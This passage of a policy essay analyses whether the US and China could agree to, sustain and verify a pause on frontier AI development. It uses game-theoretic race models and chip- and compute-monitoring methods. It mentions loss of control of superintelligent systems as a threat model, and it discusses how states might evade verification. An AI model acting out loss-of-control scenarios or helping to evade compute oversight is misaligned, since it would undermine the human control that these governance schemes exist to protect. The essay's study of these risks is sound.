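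An AI crisis would therefore be most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurt all the major powers similarly, had a clear cause, and occurred in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, setting up hotlines and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and they want developers to build in ways to shut systems down. They note that American officials drafted an amendment on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it in 2016.

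This is a large concession to people who blame political will. Wilkinson and colleagues write that some crises "generate political will", and that whether governments use a prepared treaty will depend on how much of it they have at the time. A disaster would not change the anarchy between states, so if they could agree after one, anarchy alone is not enough to prevent agreement. The study concludes that comprehensive governance is "structurally impossible" under present conditions, but the milder wording of its summary better fits a barrier that a crisis could lower.

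A realist could answer that a disaster changes countries' incentives as well as their leaders' resolve. If an uncontrolled system damaged both countries, each would expect to gain less from racing and lose less by pausing. A crisis could also make a pause harder to agree. If only one country suffered, its rival might see an opportunity, and an attack that Washington blamed on China would probably make American leaders less willing to accept equal limits.

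### Would conditions help?

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, considers a more modest proposal, a conditional pause, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026). Development would slow only for the most capable systems, once they crossed agreed risk thresholds, and the few countries able to build them would check on one another. Amir thinks geopolitics rules out even this, because each side would still have to give up an advantage while its rival might secretly be continuing development.

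He cites American chip controls as evidence. Within a year of their introduction, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls should have prevented. He also describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that people could reproduce the same vulnerability in rival systems.

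Both are examples of restraint by one side. China never agreed to the chip controls and had strong reason to evade them, whereas in a pause it would accept limits in return for American ones. The Anthropic case shows the weakness of stopping one company while others continue, which is why advocates want a global agreement. These examples do little to show that a mutual pause would fail, though Amir's point about trust does not depend on them.

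Instead of a pause, Amir proposes restraints he thinks would be self-enforcing, because each country would benefit from them whatever the other did. He would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force and set up crisis communication between the major powers. A hotline probably meets this test. The rule on human authorisation is less certain to meet it, since a military that waits for a person's decision could lose to one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to automate nuclear launch decisions, and that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to do something similar with AI.

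### When the security dilemma eases

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Combining these two conditions gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
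| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states must arm in threatening ways | A dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together |
| **Weapons look different** | States can show peaceful intentions, but aggression pays | Most stable |

Frontier AI seems closest to the most dangerous case. The same training run can improve both attack and defence, and some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. This could change, and several writers recommend developing AI that helps defenders, although Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether and how anyone can shift the balance. Jervis also thought cooperation more likely when being cheated does little harm, which favours a short pause.

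Montgomery (2006) gives a less hopeful structural reply in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*. He argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence is stronger, even aggressive states choose defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove itself. China could open one data centre to American inspectors at little risk, but it would have to open all of them to be convincing, which would be much more dangerous.

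### If racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the realist premises and use them to argue against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would then have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could hardly hide a project as large as building superintelligence. If China could steal the research, the American lead would disappear, and if it couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

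Winning the race would be dangerous too. A small lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of a system stronger than any army could be fatal to the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people in charge would gain enough power to stage a coup, so an American project meant to protect democracy could destroy it.

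Katzke and Futerman therefore see the choice between racing and restraint as a *trust dilemma*, which Carlsmith calls a stag hunt. In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of also holding back, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

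Realists can dispute the value of 0 for holding back alone, since permanent subjection to a rival might be far worse than a race that both sides could survive. If holding back alone is worth −50 and the other figures stay the same, the chance has to be above 86 percent. If a lead is decisive, a race is more dangerous, but so is misplaced trust, and the conclusion depends on which effect leaders think is larger. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where racing is the better choice. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance of an equally bad outcome if it leaves development to China, a realist government will build.

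Their optimism is also limited to controls on superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI work, and that no economy would depend on it yet. A pause in frontier AI falls between these two cases, because the systems it would stop include next year's commercial products. Their argument therefore supports a ban on superintelligence better than it supports a general pause.

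### Restraint by threat

Rivalry might produce restraint without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, so a state could threaten to disable a rival's project if it became too alarming. Knowing this, each side would avoid such projects. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

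Realists can accept most of this, because neither side has to trust the other. They can also point out that deterrence would not amount to a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to stop progress permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

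The threat might not be believable in any case. In their later paper with Rendall, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate, but by then there might be little time to stop it.

### Impossible, or costly and fragile?

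Critics who say a pause is impossible would have to show that no leaders likely to hold office would accept the sacrifices it requires. Pointing to international anarchy is not enough, because states have sometimes cooperated under it and sometimes not throughout modern history. The claim also depends on a lead in AI being decisive, or on leaders believing it is, and on monitoring being too poor to give useful warning. Nobody has yet been able to test the claim, because the United States and China have never had leaders at the same time who both clearly feared superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman start from realist assumptions but conclude that a lack of political will is a more important barrier than a lack of technical means.

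It is much easier to defend the claim that rivalry would make a pause hard to agree on and easy to break. If this is right, states should prefer short terms, quick exits and limits on things they can observe, because these reduce the harm from being cheated. Rendall and colleagues want the United States and China to avoid a race. Like Scher and colleagues, they expect better algorithms to weaken controls on chips over time, and they put more hope in sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its rival to lose control of its weapons. But sharing research would not require either country to slow down, and a pause that each could leave at short notice would give much less protection than the decades-long halt MIRI has in mind.

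## What do formal models of the race show?

Much of the dispute between the two camps is about what a government would do if it knew that its rival had stopped. If it would carry on alone, a pause needs some way of catching and punishing cheats, but if it would stop too, it only has to be convinced that its rival will really stop. Modellers assign numbers to what each side wants and calculate what each would do as a result. This cannot establish what American or Chinese leaders actually want, and nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the models are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions the answer depends on.

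### Enforcement or trust

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, presents a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds it, that country fails to align its system with probability p, which is a catastrophe for both. Otherwise it wins and the other loses. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of catastrophe is still p.

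Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. If p is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. Each cell below gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

| p = 5 percent | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **US races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets −0.45 by racing and −1.4 by pausing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −0.45, although both would get 0 if they paused. Proof that China had paused would not help, because the United States would then gain by racing alone. An agreement would have to detect cheating and punish it, and the penalty, averaged over all cheating, caught or not, would have to exceed 0.5.

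Raising p to 20 percent and leaving everything else alone produces a different game.

| p = 20 percent | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| **US races** | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Racing alone is now worse than a mutual pause, since the winner faces the same catastrophe as everyone else. This game is a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes. If each country expects the other to pause, both pause and neither wants to cheat. If each expects the other to race, both race, because racing then yields −1.8 and pausing yields −2.6. The United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 44 percent likely to do so. Inspections would still matter, but mostly to reassure each side, and the treaty could work with weaker penalties.

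The game changes when p, the probability of catastrophe, passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. This threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A reader of the essay pointed out that leaders may value winning more than these examples suggest, for instance if they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

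The value of losing does not appear in the formula, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. Fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, therefore cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that a pause requires more trust. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1 in the second table, the United States will pause only if it is at least 71 percent sure that China will too, up from 44 percent.

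*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, it gives the smallest prize worth a first strike as

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it doesn't. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, doubling D from 10 to 20 raises V* from 12 to 22, so a more terrible war is also a less tempting one. The paper compares this with a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most human mental work. There D drops out, because a state that waits does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The right-hand columns of the two tables have the same property, since the United States faces the same p whether it races or not. But this describes a government that already takes its rival's racing for granted. If the rival has stopped, stopping too removes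 the danger.

### When one country is ahead

Equal rivals are a convenient assumption, and a doubtful one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one country have an advantage. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and their paper has not been through peer review. In their model, a country that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A country is willing to pause alongside its rival if

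C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × Q − 1

C is the loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racer's system stays under control, set at 0.85. σ is uncertainty about the technology, and Q is the chance that the rival wins if both behave alike.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal countries would each match the other's pause if C were above about 1.6. If instead the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, the leader is willing to match a pause at any C, but the laggard is willing only if C is above about 3.6. If both put C at 2.5, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The laggard has little to lose by taking risks, since it would probably lose a careful contest anyway.

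More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes a pause easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for equal countries falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. The temptation to race should therefore grow as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show that more people are worried, but they are poor evidence of how much a president would give up to avoid losing control. The paper doesn't examine what happens if two governments hold different beliefs, and leaves that for later work.

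*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, likewise assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks. Each country chooses between a baseline programme and a faster one that spends less on reducing risk. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model can show when rivals might slow down but not when they might stop, because it guarantees that exactly one country builds AGI. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

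### What rivals know about each other

Earlier models were mostly about how carefully rivals would race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, where e is the enmity between them, and 0 if there is a disaster.

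Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's capability** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The race becomes safer with less enmity between teams and more dangerous with more competitors. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can also make it more dangerous. A leader who knows that the next team is close behind cuts its safety level to the capability gap divided by the level of enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can still be careful, and a weak, reckless team wins only when the others are also weak.

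This depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule with a probability. State i, with capability minus safety of kᵢ, beats state j with probability

e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners buys little, so states are more careful. Openness then makes the race safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities reduces the risk as long as m is below 6 and increases it above that.

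Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check, believed it was behind, and built in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. The paper offers one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals, so the cases illustrate the model but do little to test it.

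Verifying a pause could make the race more dangerous if it later restarts. Inspectors who can confirm that a rival has stopped will probably also learn how far it had got. If the two sides are nearly level, both governments will know that a restarted race would be close, and the models predict that they would then take larger risks to win it.

There may be ways to keep a laggard out of the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will deploy a risky technology only after catching up. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides keep the agreement because neither would gain by breaking it. A pause in frontier AI development would also require the leader to stop.

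### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Once both countries have stopped, each could restart in secret. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is more stable if the first country to defect gains only a small head start and if the agreement greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026) works out in *Agreements Have a Clock* how both factors change during a pause.

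Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. During the pause both stop building stronger systems but continue safety research. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what follows is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. There are four possible results for a country:

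- Both countries pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- It breaks out and its rival does not respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- It waits while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other doesn't race, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other does. Without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0 each, less than the 2.5 each would get if neither raced.

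Monitoring can change that. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country cheated, and let w be the response window, the months its rival has to find out and act. The rival catches the breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). It then restarts its own programme, which is a believable threat because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6. The cheat also ends up with 1.0. So a country keeps the agreement if

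2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Deterrence requires mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of catching the breakout in time. That is enough because a government that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails. At that threshold, however, a government that attempted a breakout anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Both countries also have to prefer a monitored pause to racing. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Without that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. To deter cheating at that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from the monitoring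 than it gained from the pause.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its six-month lag. Gan explains that followers learn a great deal from the leader's discoveries. In the example, this learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. As the follower catches up, it has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

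The follower's catch-up time of 12 months shrinks under the agreement because both countries keep adding compute while their AI systems stay the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. After two years, the follower has four times its original research capacity and the same gap to close. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is no longer worth keeping, even though neither country has cheated.

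| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
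| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself less dangerous. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 percent in the example raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and reduces the window needed to 5.44 months. By 31.8 months, the figure for cheaper monitoring, a 36-month pause is so close to its end that a cheat could not catch up before everyone restarted, so the figure does not mean that the deal would collapse then.

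All these dates come well before the five-year pause in Plan A would end. The pause would last longer if the parties also stopped adding compute, since compute growth shortens the window in the model. Secret progress in algorithms could shorten it too.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, that the costs and probabilities are illustrative, and that the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The cost of monitoring includes only resources and leaves out the secrets a country might reveal to inspectors. The model of AI progress determines how the window shrinks, but the date when the agreement fails depends mostly on numbers that Gan chose.

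The example also counts a breakout as a success once the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For that to count as success for the follower, a temporary lead must be valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack or threaten. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the example suggests.

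Even when monitoring is good enough and cheap enough, mutual racing is still an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, because cheating gives it 1.0 while complying risks leaving it with 0.6. So the model can show that an agreement is possible, but not that the countries would reach it.

The gains from a pause are also uncertain. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that rushing to the most advanced systems carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When both countries rush, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if the first country to finish can then remove the danger from the other's programme, and a two-year mutual pause reduces it to 7 percent. If the first country cannot remove that danger, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

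Pacing by one country alone could backfire. In the same simulation, a legal ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets a less careful rival catch up. Other forms of pacing, such as a fixed minimum share of compute for safety research, do better.

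### If leaders feared a lone racer more

We can also use Gan's figures to estimate what would happen if leaders changed their minds about the danger. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, changes only one input, the 20 percent chance of catastrophe when a single country advances.

If that chance is p₁, a breakout is worth (1 − p₁) × 5 − 0.8. It pays less than cooperating when (1 − p₁) × 5 is below 3.3, which means that p₁ is above 34 percent. At 36 percent the game looks like this, with the leader's result first:

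| p₁ = 36 percent | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.44, 2.4 |
| **Leader advances** | 2.4, 0.44 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If both governments hold this belief, they are in a stag hunt. Neither wants to break a pause that the other is keeping, so the agreement no longer needs the threat of a response. But each country still has to be about 85 percent sure that its rival will pause, because breaking out lowers its payoff by only 0.1 if the rival pauses, while waiting lowers it by 0.56 if the rival advances. Without inspections, the two governments might not be that sure of each other and might still race, even if both are very frightened.

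If only one government holds the belief, the race continues. Suppose the American government puts the chance at 36 percent and the Chinese government puts it at 20 percent. China would still get 3.2 from a breakout and 2.5 from pausing, so without monitoring it races. The United States expects this and would get 1.0 from racing but 0.44 from waiting, so it races too, even though it thinks a lone racer is very dangerous. Swapping the two countries gives the same result.

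The 34 percent threshold is only as reliable as its inputs. If control is worth 2 instead of 4, a breakout stops being worthwhile at 20 percent. If control is worth 8, the threshold rises to 43 percent, above the 40 percent assumed for a race between two countries. To make a breakout unattractive, a lone racer would then have to be more dangerous than two countries racing, which Gan's model does not allow. In this example, leaders who value control highly enough may therefore find a breakout attractive however dangerous they think it is.

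Greater fear of a race does not always make an agreement easier to reach, either. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones from the simulation, restarting the race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond if the follower broke out. The follower knows this, so the threat of a renewed race does not deter it. An agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it can hold only until month 10.4.

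### Will and structure in the same equation

Gan's condition for an agreement can be rearranged to put most of the structural quantities on one side:

η/w ≤ (C − R)/ξ

On the left, η is the cost of monitoring (27 in the example) and w is the response window. On the right, C − R is what a country gains by cooperating instead of racing (1.5), and ξ is the temptation to break out (0.383). The left side depends mainly on technology and the growth of compute, and the right side on what leaders value and how dangerous they think AI is. In the example, the right side is 3.9, and the left side rises from 2.25 at the start of the pause to 4.7 after two years.

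This resembles the comparison between the burden of a pause and the willingness to bear it, in that a change in either can make up for the other. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the window needed from 6.89 months to 3.45. A change of belief can also shorten it. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe from a lone racer at 30 percent instead of 20, the temptation falls to 0.125 and a window of 2.3 months is enough. They would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but a much milder one, and the agreement could survive with monitoring that would not have been good enough before.

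How good verification has to be therefore depends on how worried the governments are. A method too slow for two complacent governments might be adequate for two worried ones. If only one is worried, monitoring still has to deter the other. In Gan's main example, persuading only the leader leaves the limit at 18.9 months, because monitoring must still deter the follower. Persuading only the follower would remove that limit, provided the time needed to catch a cheating leader stayed at 12 months, which Gan simply assumes.

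The two sides of the equation are not completely separate, because the share of control a country could expect from a race depends on the distribution of power and also affects how tempting a breakout is. The models also treat each country as a single actor with fixed preferences, so they can't represent a president who fears donors more than the rival country.

The models also show an obstacle that neither camp makes central to its case, which is what each government expects the other to do. Two governments could both want a pause and have monitoring good enough to protect it, and still race because each believed the other would. Neither new inspection technology nor greater fear of AI would necessarily change that belief. It might change if one side took a step that was hard to fake, such as opening some of its data centres before the other had agreed to anything.

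## Could each side tell whether the other had stopped?

Existing AI systems would stay in use during a pause, so inspectors could not verify it just by checking that data centers were idle. They would have to find the chips, work out what the large clusters were being used for, and judge whether anyone was secretly developing stronger AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that the country has no large undeclared computing. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Research on new algorithms often needs far less computing, so a pause that covered such research would also need other checks.

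In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long many verification tools would take to develop. Aaron Scher works at MIRI, which wants a halt, so he has some reason to hope that governments could verify one. But he and Thiergart say that most of the methods need years of research first. Their estimates are for very motivated governments, as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and assume that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars.

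### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction of them contain AI chips. Satellites can spot a large building site, but the pictures are unlikely to show whether a data centre is for AI and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings. Searching might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but smaller ones would be easy to miss.

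New chips are fairly easy to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Governments could record each chip at the factory and keep a register of its owner and location. Inspectors would visit data centres and check a random sample of chips against the register. Cameras and guarded gates would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. All of this uses existing technology.

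Older chips are the weak point in verifying a pause, because millions of them already existed in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. Even if investigators traced 98.5 percent of them, as Plan A projects, 75,000 out of every 5 million would remain unaccounted for.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the reply limits how far away a chip can be. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and current chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

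The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's, except in the last row, which follows Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | Time to develop | Main cost to the inspected country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Chips missing from their declared site | Under 1 year | A rival learns how much compute it has, and where |
| Inspectors who count chips | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Foreigners enter its data centres |
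| Monitored gates and fences | Chips that move between inspections | Under 2 years | Permanent foreign monitoring |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that leave their declared area | 2–4 years | It may have to replace chips |
| Satellite images | Construction of large sites | Under 1 year | Little, since rivals already take them |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Work that does not match the declaration | 2–3 years, including production and fitting | It has to trust a device inside its own servers |
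| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Ready now | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets |

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to check how the chips have been used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. To be sure that nobody had used them for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to account for 99.4 percent of the chips' time. With a limit of 10²⁶, they would have to account for only 37 percent. A higher limit is much easier to check, but it permits more powerful systems, especially as algorithms improve.

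One way to check an owner's records is to repeat a sample of the work in a separate data centre that both countries trust. The centre would report only whether the results matched, keeping the code and the model secret. Scher and Thiergart admit that building one is "a tall order", because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, but they doubt that it could reliably tell training from ordinary use if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. It would work better if inspectors could read the code once, while recording the normal pattern of electricity use. After that, inspectors would only need to watch for changes.

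Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the volume of data that large training runs need. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the equipment needs only small changes. But the restriction might also block image and video services, and new training methods could make it useless.

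A more ambitious design seals a small secure processor in a box with each AI chip. The processor compares the chip's work with what the chip's owner has declared, and if anyone tampers with the box, it destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that read the traffic between chips. Technicians could add some versions of both to existing hardware, which would be faster than replacing it.

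*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and lists physical inspection, power monitoring and trade-data analysis among those governments could use now. Meters built into chips, proof that a training run took place as declared, and hardware off-switches are still in research and development, though a treaty would need these tools most.

Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. But that would mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres, and perhaps letting them read code, because methods that reveal less would not be ready until later.

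The time inspectors would take to notice a violation is harder to estimate. The 10,000 chips in the example could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, so inspectors who came every three months would discover it afterwards, if at all. A run of 10²⁶ would take more than seven months, so they could discover it before it finished. The response window, which is several months and shrinking in Gan's model, would determine whether either discovery came in time.

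### Research that needs few chips

The MIRI draft would ban some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a research ban. It cites a study of the techniques behind two advanced models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small, and the draft would allow 16 unmonitored H100s, which would be enough for much of the research it forbids.

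But many ideas that work in experiments on a few chips fail in large systems, so researchers have to test them with more compute, which is easier to detect. Inspectors could also review training on monitored chips for methods that did not exist before the pause. This would make it risky to use a better algorithm in the largest data centres, though it would not stop anyone from inventing one.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find secret projects. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. At known AI companies, software could screen code for forbidden research, and auditors could work on site permanently, as resident inspectors have at American nuclear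 power plants since 1978.

Rewards and interviews require no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government. Baker and colleagues say that would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years after the Gulf War of 1991. It came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

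Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret state project, whose staff would be following their government's orders.

Whistleblowers would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research. At present, a secret project needs rare experts, any of whom might talk. Once AI could do their work, the project would mainly need chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects a substantial shift in this direction within several years, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

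### What inspectors might learn

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive and usually leaves both sides worse off. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to let inspectors go everywhere because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help an enemy win a war or an arms race. They found the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

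In their model, one state decides in each round whether to arm in secret while the other watches. The first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

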